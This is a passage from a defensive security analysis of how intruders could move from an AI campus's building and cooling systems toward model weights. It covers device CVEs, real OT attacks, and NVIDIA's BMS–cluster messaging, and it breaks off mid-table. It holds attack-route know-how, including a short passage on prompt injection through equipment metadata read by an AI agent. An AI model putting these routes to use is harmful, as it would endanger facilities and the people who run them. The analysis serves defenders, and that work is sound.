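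CISA says the worst flaw can be exploited only if unencrypted web access (HTTP) is turned on, which it isn't by default. KoreLogic says the attacker needs HTTP only to force a restart, which activates the attacker's code, and that an ordinary restart or upgrade would activate it too. Operators therefore shouldn't treat leaving HTTP off as a substitute for the fix.

Version 9.0 fixes the flaw, but Schneider supplies it on request through its customer care center, so someone has to know about the flaw and ask. Installing it shouldn't interrupt power or cooling, since the software mainly monitors the equipment, but staff would need another way to receive alarms in the meantime. An attacker with root access to this server would have a general-purpose Linux machine that normally exchanges data with equipment all over the site, so few people would find it odd that it contacts so many devices.

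### Refrigeration controllers, and the lack of CDU advisories

Several of the newest advisories are about commercial refrigeration. *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that in November 2026 CISA warned of a flaw in Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA controllers, with a severity score of 9.8, that attackers can exploit without logging in. They can use it to restart the controller's web server, and CISA calls code execution "hypothetically" possible. Danfoss plans to fix the flaw in version 5.5.x and advises customers to keep the controllers off the public internet and use the Strict mode setting until then. *Hackers Probe Newly Disclosed Flaws in Copeland Refrigeration Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that VulnCheck disclosed 14 flaws in Copeland's XWEB EVO controllers the same month, and that attackers quickly targeted two of them.

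These products mostly cool food, so an AI campus may have none outside its kitchens. But they show that an operator may have little time between disclosure and attack, and that a fix may not exist when it is needed.

None of these advisories covers a CDU, and public ones appear to be rare. Their rarity is only weak evidence that CDUs are safe. The Uptime Institute (2025) looked at 20 suppliers of data center management software and found that only three products had any CVEs in two years. It thought the other suppliers had probably found flaws too. Reporting is voluntary in most places. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act was due to require reports from September 2026, but only of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Buyers of CDUs should ask who made the controller and network card inside, since those parts may have advisories under another company's name.

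Counts of CVEs need the same caution. In *OT security*, O'Brien (2025) found 88 CVEs from December 2024 to August 2025 in OT products from Honeywell, Johnson Controls, Schneider Electric and Siemens, up 13% from 78 in the previous 12 months. The later period is only nine months, so the monthly rate rose by about half. O'Brien also concludes that OT is significantly more vulnerable than data center management software because OT CVEs have a higher average score (7.7 against 6.4). That doesn't follow if most makers of management software publish nothing. O'Brien describes the four OT companies as proactive about documenting flaws, so a long list of CVEs may partly reflect a maker's efforts to find flaws.

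Even published advisories are easy to miss. CISA files the Trane and Data Center Expert advisories under critical manufacturing, and Vertiv's under communications and energy. A campus that followed only the information technology sector would see none of them. In the same week as the Trane advisory, CISA also published advisories for a Honeywell BMS controller and for Lantronix devices that connect serial equipment to a network, as listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–241)* (2026). Searching by the makers and models in the campus's inventory is more reliable than following advisories by sector.

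### Flaws for an outage and flaws for a base

The table is ordered from flaws that mainly help cause an outage to flaws that also give an attacker a machine to work from. CVSS version 3 scores are in parentheses.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Use in an outage | Use as a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trane server crash (7.5) | Network access | Interrupts web and BACnet services | None |
| Danfoss overflow (9.8) | Network access | Restarts the web server | Hypothetical |
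| Vertiv login bypass (9.8) | Network access | Shuts off UPS output | Opens the way to the overflow |
| Trane unprotected data (5.8) | Network access | May allow commands to cooling equipment | Map of the building network, no code execution |
| Vertiv overflow (9.8) | A login, or the bypass | Control of the card | Possible code execution on a Linux card |
| APC cloud connection (9.0) | A way to interfere with the UPS's cloud connection | Can cut power or damage the UPS | Code execution, and altered firmware that lasts |
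| CyberPower and Dataprobe chains (up to 9.8) | Network access | Cuts power to connected equipment | Code execution on the management system or PDU |
| Trane technician login (8.1) | Network access, SSH turned on | Control of cooling | Root access to the controller |
| Niagara chain (4.1 and 7.2) | Interception, unencrypted logs, an administrator's click | Control of building systems | Root access on some devices, control of Niagara on others |
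| Data Center Expert chain (10.0) | Network access, HTTP on for an immediate attack | Loss of monitoring | Root access to a Linux server |

Everything in the last column is at most an initial foothold for stealing weights by this route, since none of the flaws gives access to the weights themselves.

### Why patching is not enough

A campus could install every fix above and still have equipment that an intruder can control, partly because of the equipment's age. A chiller may outlast several generations of the servers it cools, and its controller often stays with it. O'Brien notes that many operators rely on OT that is at least a decade old, and that some of it may be too old to patch. Five US agencies advise owners to retire refrigeration devices that the maker no longer supports, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The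 advice is sound, but replacing a controller in a working cooling plant is a construction project, and the owner may have to keep the old one for another budget year.

Even after a flaw is public and a patch is available, staff have to wait for a maintenance window to install it. With a spare chiller, they can update one controller at a time, but not during a heat wave or while another chiller is under repair. An update can also go wrong, so CISA's reminder to analyze the impact before deploying defensive measures is reasonable for cooling equipment.

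Network isolation can slow patching. CISA's *Copeland XWEB and XWEB Pro OS Command Injection* (2026) describes an update that controllers can download directly from the maker's servers, but only if they have internet access. On an isolated network, someone has to bring the file in by another route and check it first. This takes more work but is better than opening a permanent connection for occasional updates.

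Attackers can misuse some equipment without exploiting a flaw. A fully patched controller that uses basic BACnet or Modbus will still obey a command from any machine that can reach it. Because the controller is working as designed, there is no CVE to search for and no update to install. O'Brien recommends replacing these protocols with secured versions, such as BACnet/SC and Modbus/TCP Security, where possible, but old controllers may support neither. In that case, it helps to set safe ranges on the devices below the controller, so that a false command can't push a temperature too far. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies' advice includes this measure. It reduces the damage from a bad command but doesn't stop an attacker from using the controller as a base.

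### Denying access to the flaws

The equipment's age and missing patches matter much less if an attacker can't reach it, because every flaw in the table requires the attacker to send traffic to the device or interfere with its traffic, as does an unauthenticated Modbus command. Equipment makers also rely on restricting network access. In CISA's *Trane Tracer*, an earlier advisory, Trane recommends isolating its controllers on a VLAN and exposing no inbound ports to the internet.

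How well the reply works depends on which boundary it refers to. A boundary between the internet and the facility network keeps out strangers, but it has to let in some contractors and may leave cloud connections open. Armis recommends that UPS units communicate only with a few management machines and Schneider's cloud. Two of the TLStorm flaws affect that cloud connection, so Armis wants customers to install the patches as well. The boundary also doesn't help against someone already inside. Exploiting two of the six Data Center Expert flaws requires access to the server's console, and an infected UPS card or a contractor's laptop may already be on the same network as the next target.

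Separating the facility network from the network that holds the model weights protects better against theft than fixing flaws in individual devices, though not against outages. Root access to a monitoring server does little to help an attacker steal weights if that server has no path to the machines that hold them. This protection doesn't depend on finding every flaw in thousands of pumps, meters and breakers.

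Network segmentation depends on the equipment that forms the boundary. A few weeks after TLStorm, Armis found five flaws in Aruba and Avaya network switches with the same root cause, misuse of the same encryption library. An attacker could use them to take over a switch and break the segmentation it enforced. Armis concluded that segmentation "can no longer be considered a sufficient security measure". That is fair for a VLAN on a vulnerable switch, but it doesn't apply to two networks that share no switch. A campus that relies on shared switches and firewalls should patch them before the chillers.

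## What attackers have done with building and power controls

How strong a boundary has to be depends on who will try to get past it, and earlier attacks are the best guide to that. Most attackers in the known cases wanted to break something rather than steal data, but anyone guarding model weights can still learn from them because a thief coming through the facility network would have to get into it in similar ways.

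### Refrigerators in Europe

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers forced refrigerators and freezers across France into their defrost cycle, which normally heats them briefly to clear ice. The temperature in some of them rose to 50°C, according to IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026). French authorities later counted about 700 affected sites and at least 15 fires, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). Most of the sites were supermarkets, but the attackers also targeted Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

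Many of the refrigeration controllers came from Danfoss. The French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, soon added Copeland and Dixell equipment to its alert. Danfoss said that most of its affected controllers were either too old to receive security updates or running outdated firmware. It hasn't confirmed how the attackers got in. Infosecurity Magazine's *France* suggests that they exploited known flaws over the internet. This is plausible, since IPinfo had found 1,331 Danfoss control panels on French internet addresses a few days earlier.

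One chain, Coopérative U, reported attacks on 80 of its 2,000 stores. It doesn't buy directly from Danfoss and got the system through its refrigeration contractors. A campus that buys chillers through contractors may not know whose controllers are inside them either.

Attackers hit more than 100 further sites on the night of November 1, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these sites were in at least 12 countries. Temperatures also rose in cold rooms at three French blood banks after someone compromised one of the blood service's equipment providers, and staff had to move some of the blood. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives the temperature as 110°C, which was more likely the setting than the actual temperature of any room.

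The best-documented intrusion that night was at a commercial refrigeration site with a Copeland controller. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) relays an analysis by the information-sharing group Ransom-ISAC. The intruders logged in with the factory password, read the settings of 31 devices and made 743 changes. They set some temperatures to 110°C and 150°C and sent commands to mute alarms and lock the keypads on-site staff would have used. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, so patching alone would not have stopped them.

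### The official warning and the fall in exposed devices

On November 5, CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies published a joint fact sheet about attacks on refrigeration systems worldwide. Their first recommendation was to take control panels off the internet. According to Help Net Security, they also warned of a "denial-of-view condition", in which staff can't see current temperatures. On a campus, operators who trusted a false or frozen reading could lose the time they need to respond.

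Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre had advised two days earlier that restricting connections to service providers' known addresses should be only a temporary measure, according to MeriTalk. The blood bank case supports that caution, because an attacker who has taken over a provider's systems may connect from an approved address.

Many owners had already disconnected their controllers. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed devices, found that the number of exposed Danfoss control panels in France fell 71% between October 11 and October 14, from 1,825 to 537. Patched and unpatched versions disappeared at about the same rate, so Censys concluded that owners were unplugging the controllers rather than updating them. In other countries the count fell about 17%, from 1,166 to 966. By November 5, exposure across the affected Danfoss and Copeland products had fallen by 53%.

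The speed of the French response suggests that many stores could manage without the connection, at least for a few days. Censys counts only what is visible from the internet, so its figures can't show whether an intruder had already moved from a controller to another machine, or whether an owner replaced the exposed line with a cellular link that scans don't detect.

### Who attacked the refrigerators

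On November 9, France blamed the October attacks on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Investigators cited internet addresses linked to Iran, Farsi words in the traces the hackers left, and methods that matched the unit's earlier campaigns, according to Poireault's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026). UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that infrastructure linked to the group had been used to search for equipment over Modbus.

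The attribution for October is fairly strong because French intelligence and cyber agencies signed a joint report and, according to Reuters' sources, Microsoft had privately reached the same view about two weeks earlier. However, attackers can fake language traces and copy methods, and Reuters could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", as quoted in ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

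The attribution doesn't extend to the November attacks. Martin notes that the French report doesn't address them, and Poireault notes that the attribution excludes the blood service. Infosecurity Magazine has since linked both waves to Iranian state actors, but gave no separate evidence for November. Two pro-Russian groups have claimed the supermarket attacks, but investigators haven't confirmed their claims. The altered settings are little evidence of who was responsible, because anyone with administrative access could have changed them.

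Experts told Reuters that the October attack looked easy. If France is right, a state unit used methods an amateur could use, so a simple attack is poor evidence of an unskilled attacker. One of the unit's alleged front groups, Cyber Isnaad Front, had already claimed an attack on an Israeli food plant in the spring. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers infected the plant's office computers and took over printers and cameras. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), in what appears to be an account of the same incident, says that a refrigeration unit failed and released refrigerant, and that the attackers understood the weaknesses of its safety systems. Neither account explains whether the attackers reached the refrigeration controls through the office computers, reached the office computers through the controls, or broke into each separately.

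### Cooling controllers as relays

The security company SecurityScorecard found hijacked Copeland cooling controllers that were sending spam and relaying other people's traffic, which is closer to theft than ruining food is. One controller, in Namibia, worked as a tunnel and accounted for 71% of the traffic the company examined. Another, in Trinidad and Tobago, contacted more than 10,000 other machines in less than a day.

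SecurityScorecard thinks the attackers probably bypassed the login through a known flaw, but it has only low to medium confidence in its overall findings. It has not linked the attackers to the attacks on European refrigerators, and Help Net Security reports no attempt to reach other machines at the same sites. The findings still suggest that a refrigeration controller can relay attackers' traffic without its owner noticing. A thief needs such a relay both to send commands into a campus and to get the model weights out. SecurityScorecard points out that security teams don't usually watch or log these devices, so the relay could run for months.

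### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams, says the attackers got in through FortiGate devices that served as both firewall and remote login gateway. Each device accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication.

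Once inside, the attackers targeted the remote terminal units (RTUs), the computers a grid operator uses to monitor and control a substation. On Hitachi units, they used a default account to install corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly. Some of these units could check firmware signatures, but nobody had turned the feature on. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

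Many of the farms had divided their networks into VLANs, but the attackers had administrative control of the firewall and could give themselves access to every part of the network. A campus that uses one device for both vendor logins and internal separation has the same weakness.

A smaller case from the same day is more useful to an AI campus. At a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, a steam turbine and the water treatment system suddenly stopped. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

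1. The intruders took over the firewall at a wind farm and from there logged in to its cellular router.
2. The router connected to a private cellular network that the grid operator used to communicate with its customers' sites. The network let any device on it contact any other.
3. They scanned that network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password.
4. Through this controller they entered the plant's control network, explored it for a week, and then stopped the industrial controllers that ran the turbine and water treatment.

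The intruders failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, but this hardly hindered them because they were already inside. Staff reacted quickly enough that customers kept their heat and electricity.

The wind farm had followed the grid operator's main security rule, which required the operator and the RTU to communicate over a serial line, which limits what can pass. But no rule covered the router's administrative interface, which the farm had connected to its ordinary network by Ethernet. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to enter a control network through a private cellular network, and it considers similar configurations common in other countries.

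The attackers also spent months inside a much larger heating plant, which serves nearly half a million customers. They stole sensitive documents and the database of the plant's Windows accounts, then tried to erase its computers, but security software blocked them. This intrusion comes closest of all these to what someone stealing model weights would have to do, but the attackers got in through a remote login to the company's office network, not through its heating equipment.

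CERT Polska found that the infrastructure used in the main attacks overlapped with that of a group publicly reported to be interested in the energy sector. It knew of no earlier destructive attack by that group. The Record reports a formal attribution to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

### UPS systems in Ukraine, and Volt Typhoon's access

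In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They got into the office networks through malicious email attachments, stole remote login credentials, and used the companies' own control systems to open breakers. According to a US government alert of February 2016, based partly on interviews with staff at the companies, the attackers also reportedly used a remote management interface to schedule shutdowns of the servers' uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), in order to slow the recovery. The case is well documented, but nobody has shown that the UPSs gave the attackers a way in. They reached the UPSs from inside the companies' networks.

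US agencies attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese government, which denies the link. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and their partners reported that the group had broken into the IT networks of several US communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. It often entered through flaws in internet-facing firewalls, routers and remote login equipment, then used stolen administrator accounts and ordinary system tools, which made it hard to notice. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

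The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future conflict, and they listed tampering with the heating and cooling of server rooms among the possible effects. They were warning about what the group's access could allow, and did not report that it had overheated any servers. The five years matter more for a boundary that has to protect weights, because an intruder who can wait that long can also wait for a contractor to open a temporary connection or for a new flaw in the firewall.

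### Target and its refrigeration contractor

In the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer, attackers stole login credentials from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, and used them to enter a system that Target provided for its suppliers. People often cite the breach as proof that hackers can enter a company through its air conditioning, but the public record does not support that reading. Fazio said its connection was only for billing, contract submission and project management, and that it did not monitor or control Target's cooling remotely.

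From there the attackers eventually put malware on Target's checkout terminals and stole about 40 million card numbers. A 2014 report by US Senate staff describes the main stages, but outsiders still don't know exactly how the attackers got from the supplier system to the terminals. No public evidence shows that they went through a cooling controller.

The breach is still relevant to a campus because a contractor's login gave attackers a way into systems unrelated to the contractor's work. Cutting every chiller off from the network would not have prevented the breach. A review of facility connections should therefore include supplier portals, invoicing accounts and shared document systems, even though none of them controls a machine.

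### Suspected and claimed attacks

In August 2026, freezers failed overnight at grocery stores on US military bases. According to MeriTalk, Reuters identified at least six stores and reported that the Defense Department was treating the failures as suspected hacking. MTPR reports that by November 9 the department had not publicly concluded that they were cyberattacks. The timing and effects resemble those of the European attacks, but a bad update or a contractor's mistake could also spoil food in several stores at once. These cases shouldn't count toward a threat model until investigators publish a finding.

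TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) also mentions a British power plant that went offline for several days that August. It names neither the plant nor the method, so campus operators can learn little from the case.

A claim from April 2026 concerns data centers more directly. The threat intelligence company Vecert said that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data center called STOR and the power equipment supplier Alpha Technologies. Killnet claimed access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks. Claroty repeats the claim and reproduces the attackers' images of their "alleged control" of equipment screens, but does not independently confirm the number.

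Such images could come from a monitoring account that can view devices but not control them. Even if the numbers are right, access to a supplier's list of 120,000 devices wouldn't necessarily give an attacker access to the networks around them. The claim is a reason to ask a UPS supplier what its staff can access and change, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used a UPS to reach a server.

### From a data center's facility network to its servers

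None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an intruder moving from a data center's facility network to its servers. The intrusion at the smaller Polish plant comes closest, because the intruders used one controller to enter a network behind a firewall, but the devices they reached were other industrial controllers. This section covers only prominent cases, so there may be public examples of such a move elsewhere.

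Even a thorough search that found no cases of quiet theft would be weak evidence that none had happened. The smaller Polish plant at first blamed its outage on a contractor's mistake, and the investigation took more than three months because the attackers had damaged the controller they used to get in. If the turbine had not stopped, there might have been no investigation. Someone copying files would not need to stop a turbine, and a company that discovers such a theft may have strong reasons not to publish how the thief got in.

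The lack of public cases can be fairly good evidence against attacks by ordinary criminals, but it is very weak evidence against theft by spies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender puts the chance that such a theft has ever happened at 20% and believes that only one in ten would become public. Finding no public case should then lower the estimate only to about 18%. Ransomware users announce themselves, so their attacks are more likely to become public. If nine in ten ransomware attacks by this route would become public, the same 20% would fall to about 2%.

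The route may also have been rare until recently. NVIDIA published its specification for exchanging messages between building systems and the cluster manager only in 2025. If earlier sites lacked such a link, the absence of known cases there is weak evidence about the campuses that now have one.

A better argument that the risk is small is that a thief already inside an AI company's office network may have a shorter way to the weights than through the chiller controls. In Ukraine, in the Volt Typhoon cases and at the larger Polish plant, the intruders started in ordinary IT networks and turned to physical equipment afterwards. The argument probably holds at most companies today, but it weakens as a company strengthens its other defenses, because a determined attacker will look for systems that are still poorly defended.

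### The attacker to plan for

To prevent outages, the boundary around the facility network has to stop almost anyone. The attack on the Copeland controller required only a factory password and an internet connection, so anyone from a teenager to a state agency could have carried it out.

The weights need protection from a smaller group of more capable people. Attackers linked to states have already shown the patience and most of the skills that the early steps require, though not yet, as far as these cases show, in a theft by this route. The boundary around the weight-bearing network should hold against someone who:

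- has a contractor's working login, or control of the contractor's own systems;
- already controls equipment on the facility network, possibly including the BMS;
- can administer the firewall that the facility team uses for remote access;
- can stay for months or years and use a forgotten controller to relay traffic.

The third condition is the most demanding, and some operators will consider it excessive. But at the Polish wind farms, the attackers took control of the firewall before they touched any RTUs, and every barrier that depended on it failed. If facility staff can open the path to the weights by changing a rule on their own firewall, an intruder with their password can do the same.

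## The link between the building management system and the cluster manager

Operators of liquid-cooled clusters deliberately connect the BMS to the cluster manager because the two systems share the job of cutting power and coolant when there is a leak. A campus would therefore lose more by removing this link than by removing a forgotten modem. How extensive the link must be depends on which messages the shutdown requires.

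### Why leak response involves both systems

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems are liquid-cooled racks of 72 graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA describes leak sensors at three levels. Sensors inside each tray monitor the cold plates and the manifold, the pipework that divides coolant among them. Sensing ropes and spot sensors cover the rack's piping, and others cover the coolant distribution units (CDUs) and the building's pipes.

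The tray sensors report to the tray's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can monitor the tray and switch it off even if the main operating system has crashed. The BMC passes leak events to the cluster manager over Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The rack and building sensors report to the BMS.

Neither system has all the leak data or controls all the equipment. The cluster manager can switch off single trays and a rack's power shelves, while the BMS controls the rack's breakers and coolant valves.

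If a cold plate in one compute tray starts to drip, the tray's BMC detects the leak, starts a shutdown timer and notifies the cluster manager. The cluster manager opens a service ticket and notifies the BMS, which takes no action. Coolant keeps flowing through the rack until a technician arrives, presumably because the valves serve the whole rack and closing them would stop all the other trays.

If the leak is in the rack's own piping, a sensing rope signals the BMS. The BMS then opens all the breakers to the rack, closes the supply and return valves, and notifies the cluster manager. The cluster manager plays no part in the shutdown, but the notice may help it move work to other racks.

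The cluster manager can also conclude from several tray alarms that a whole rack is leaking, and then both systems have to act. In the Mission Control manual from NVIDIA (2025), the default rule for this has a minimum of three leaking devices, although the text beside it at one point has "more than 3". The full response looks like this:

| Leak | Detects it | Receives notice | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
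| One compute tray | Tray's BMC | Cluster manager, then BMS | BMC starts the shutdown timer |
| One switch tray | Tray's BMC | Cluster manager, then BMS | Cluster manager powers off the tray |
| Several trays in a rack | BMCs and cluster manager | BMS | Cluster manager cuts the power shelves' output; BMS opens breakers and closes valves |
| Rack piping | BMS | Cluster manager | BMS opens breakers and closes valves |
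| A row's piping | BMS | Cluster manager | BMS opens breakers to every rack in the row and stops its CDU |

A leak in several trays is the only case in which the BMS needs a message before it can act. That message contains two yes-or-no requests per rack, one for power and one for coolant. The 25 kinds of value the BMS publishes help run the campus, but the documented shutdown of a leaking rack doesn't depend on them.

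False alarms complicate the response to leaks. A sample log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* shows a manifold sensor reporting a large leak in January 2026 and returning to normal 101 seconds later. The log doesn't show whether any coolant escaped. Acting on such an alarm immediately may shut down a tray that isn't leaking, but waiting to confirm it may let liquid reach live electronics. According to the manual, administrators can set a grace period, which defaults to zero in new rules.

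### Head nodes as clients of the BMS's broker

In Mission Control, these messages travel over MQTT through a broker that the customer or its BMS contractor supplies. NVIDIA's example sets up a client service on every head node that connects to the broker, subscribes to all topics under a common prefix and publishes the cluster manager's requests. The service also appears to pass messages to the cluster manager's main program through a pipe, so two programs on the head node may process each message. Operators can forward selected readings to Prometheus, a monitoring database, which would also process them.

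NVIDIA asks for network connectivity "to and from" the broker, but an MQTT client opens the connection and messages travel both ways over it, so the firewall can block every connection that starts on the broker's side. Staff should also check whether the cluster manager determines that a CDU is running by pinging the CDU's address or by using the time of the latest MQTT reading. The timestamp is safer because pinging requires a path from the cluster to the CDU that bypasses the broker.

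NVIDIA says the firewall and TLS (the encryption that also protects websites) it recommends for the broker avoid mixing IT and OT traffic. This is only partly true, because the head node still has to process whatever the BMS sends.

The configuration example doesn't clearly follow the recommendation. It uses port 1883, the usual port for unencrypted MQTT (8883 is usual for TLS), and gives the transport as plain TCP. But it also requires a certificate and checks the broker's hostname, which normally makes sense only with TLS. TLS runs over TCP, and NVIDIA's DSX Exchange accepts TLS connections on port 1883, so neither setting rules out TLS.

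An installer could therefore copy NVIDIA's example and still not know whether the link was encrypted. The example doesn't establish that deployed systems are unencrypted, because its own connection may have been encrypted and customers can choose other settings. Staff can find out by capturing traffic between the head node and the broker, since topic names and temperatures are readable if there is no encryption. They should also check that the broker refuses a client without a valid certificate.

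Even if traffic is encrypted, the broker needs permissions that limit which clients can publish to which topics. Without them, a compromised power monitoring server could send an isolation request that appears to come from the cluster manager. In Mission Control the broker is part of the BMS, so the BMS contractor may set these permissions, and the cluster team needs to see them.

### DSX Exchange

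DSX Exchange, NVIDIA's open-source event bus for AI campuses, puts the broker in NVIDIA's software stack, and the building management system connects to it as a client. This lets the cluster's owner control the broker's permissions, but it requires a path from the facility network to a server on the computing side.

The BMS publishes two kinds of message for each sensor or control. A value message contains a number, a timestamp and a quality flag for the reading. A metadata message describes what the number measures, in which unit and on which piece of equipment. The BMS repeats both every 100 seconds, even if nothing has changed.

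NVIDIA's guide bases write permissions on topic names. The BMS can write only under its own prefix, and each computing application can write only under a prefix that contains its identifier. The BMS publishes the metadata for every value, including those that applications write, and the metadata names the application responsible. According to NVIDIA's *Rack Integration*, an application should publish a rack value only if the metadata names that application.

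That last rule works only if the application follows it. NVIDIA's *DSX Exchange* describes the bus as "schema agnostic", which means the broker controls which clients may write to a topic but doesn't check what they write. A client with permission to publish a temperature could publish 9,000 degrees or a malformed message, and the recipient would have to reject it.

For BMS and other OT equipment, NVIDIA's *Authentication* specifies mutual TLS, in which the broker and the client each present a certificate. When a client connects, an authentication service reads the name in its certificate and gives it its topic permissions. NVIDIA says every signal therefore has "a verified origin", but that origin could be a BMS server that an intruder controls.

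The authentication service can also grant permissions to clients that present no credentials. NVIDIA warns against enabling this in production. But its *Integrator Quickstart* describes a local test environment where anonymous access is on by default, and a sample configuration in its deployment instructions includes an entry for it. A contractor who builds the production system from the test files could leave anonymous access on.

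Heartbeats let each side detect that the other has gone offline. In DSX Exchange, the BMS and each active application publish a timestamp every 10 seconds, while Mission Control uses a single shared value with a five-second interval. If an application stops publishing, NVIDIA wants the BMS to return to its default or fail-safe control. A heartbeat is not evidence that the readings are true, because an intruder in the BMS could leave it running.

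### Where the broker sits and which software uses the readings

NVIDIA's architecture has a common services cluster and one or more control plane clusters, each with its own event bus. These clusters are groups of servers that run supporting software, separate from the compute nodes. Outside clients connect through a gateway. The gateway decrypts traffic on port 1883, but traffic on the mutual TLS port stays encrypted until it reaches the broker, which is another reason for the BMS to use mutual TLS.

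Three routing lists determine which topics pass between the layers, and they must not overlap. If the same topic pattern appears in two lists, the broker can crash repeatedly without showing the installer an error message. Leak shutdown shouldn't depend entirely on the broker, since a configuration mistake could stop it.

The architecture describes several uses for the messages:

- Power management software called DPS uses live power readings to decide how much power the computing equipment may draw. NVIDIA says this can recover up to 40% of stranded capacity, meaning power that the site has but can't otherwise use.
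- Node management software called NICo receives leak events, takes the affected nodes out of service and moves their work elsewhere within seconds.
- Cooling agents use GPU temperatures to predict heat and request a different coolant temperature before it arrives.

The bus can also carry grid signals to the software that schedules computing jobs.

NICo is the most sensitive of these recipients where theft is concerned. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, it manages physical servers throughout their working life and keeps different customers' workloads apart. Software with that job usually has extensive control over the servers. NICo's stated principle that "The machine is untrustworthy" applies to the servers it manages, and the operator should treat leak messages with the same suspicion.

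NVIDIA also wants AI agents to work across the whole site, and says they will be able to use provisioning, networking and monitoring tools through MCP, a standard interface between AI models and software. An agent that can both read facility data and provision servers would connect the building and cluster systems within one program, regardless of what the firewall between them allowed. NVIDIA's *Deploying Release Candidates* covers an agent gateway for DSX whose bridge component is off by default. Operators should leave the bridge off unless they have a specific use for it, and should not give administrative tools to any agent that reads facility data.

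### False readings and hostile messages from the BMS

An intruder who controls the BMS gains little from a false leak report, because they can already open the breakers and close the valves. False power readings could do more. If they were too low, DPS might let servers draw more than a circuit can carry, until a breaker tripped. If they were too high, DPS might slow the computing unnecessarily. The rack's power shelves report their own input power to the cluster manager, so operators can compare the two sources and stop automatic changes when they disagree.

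An attacker can also use messages to exploit the software that processes them. Value messages give little opportunity for this because they contain only three numbers, although a badly written program might mishandle a number of unexpected size. Metadata gives an attacker more options because contractors choose the equipment names and status labels, and can add free-form tags that other programs may have to parse. An overlong name might trigger a bug in one of those programs. If an AI agent reads the metadata, an attacker could also put text in a name that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

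Metadata rarely changes, so it doesn't need a live path into the cluster. Staff could export it from the BMS at commissioning, review it and publish the approved copy from a machine on the cluster side. The link would then carry only numbers. Every new sensor would require another manual update, which would irritate the contractor but is reasonable on a campus that protects valuable model weights.

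### Requests from a compromised cluster

An intruder who controls the cluster manager can send the BMS requests to isolate racks. Under NVIDIA's guide, the BMS has final authority over every request but is also expected to carry out isolation requests. The BMS can't check a yes-or-no request against minimum and maximum values, and it has no sensors inside the trays to confirm a leak.

The BMS could instead limit how many racks it isolates on request. It might isolate the first two automatically and require an operator to confirm any others requested in the same hour. A large leak from shared piping should also trigger the BMS's own sensors, and the limit wouldn't apply to isolations triggered by those sensors.

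Such a limit reduces the harm that a compromised cluster can do through the BMS, but it can't prevent an outage, because the cluster manager can cut power on its own. The default building policy in NVIDIA's manual triggers a power-off for a whole row of racks when five devices in it are leaking, for a room at seven and for a building at 11. If the rules work as listed, someone who could forge 11 tray alarms might power off the computing equipment in a whole building without sending the BMS any messages.

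Numerical limits work better for coolant temperature. Coolant that is too warm can make processors slow down or overheat, and coolant below the dew point can cause condensation near the electronics. NVIDIA recommends a minimum, a maximum and a maximum rate of change. These limits belong in the BMS or, better, the CDU's controller, where an intruder in the cluster can't change them. The minimum should rise and fall with the room's humidity, because a temperature that is safe in winter may cause condensation in summer.

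The cooling agent should have its own identity on the broker and no administrative rights in the cluster. Someone who took over the agent could then request temperatures and do little else. The BMS should accept a request only from the application named in its metadata. Under NVIDIA's checklist, the BMS can read every application's values, so a carelessly configured BMS might accept a temperature request from the wrong application.

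An attacker can also use a request to exploit a flaw in the BMS software, just as they can use a reading to exploit one in a cluster program. A thief who already had the weights might use such a flaw in the BMS to reach the facility network and send the weights out through a vendor's connection.

### From publishing a reading to reading the weights

Permission to publish a reading does not give access to weights. Someone who publishes a false temperature can change what a dashboard shows and perhaps what automated software does next. To steal weights from that position, an attacker would need a flaw that allows code execution in a program that receives the message, and the broker and any filter would have to let the triggering message through. The attacker would then need enough privilege, access to readable weights and a way to send them out.

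The number of failures an attacker needs depends on where the receiving program runs. If it runs on a dashboard server with no access to the cluster, an attacker who exploits a code execution flaw in it still needs other failures to reach the weights. On a head node, the same flaw may also provide the necessary privileges and credentials, especially if the program has full control of the machine instead of a restricted account. Even a correctly configured broker wouldn't stop the attack if the message that triggered the flaw was a permitted one.

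### Four ways to build the link

NVIDIA publishes no guaranteed speed for these messages. It provides benchmark tools for DSX Exchange, but its *Validation* says the tests "do not define product targets". The speeds in this table are therefore estimates based on how each design works, so operators should time the whole shutdown on their own equipment.

| Design | Speed | Lost function | Exposure |
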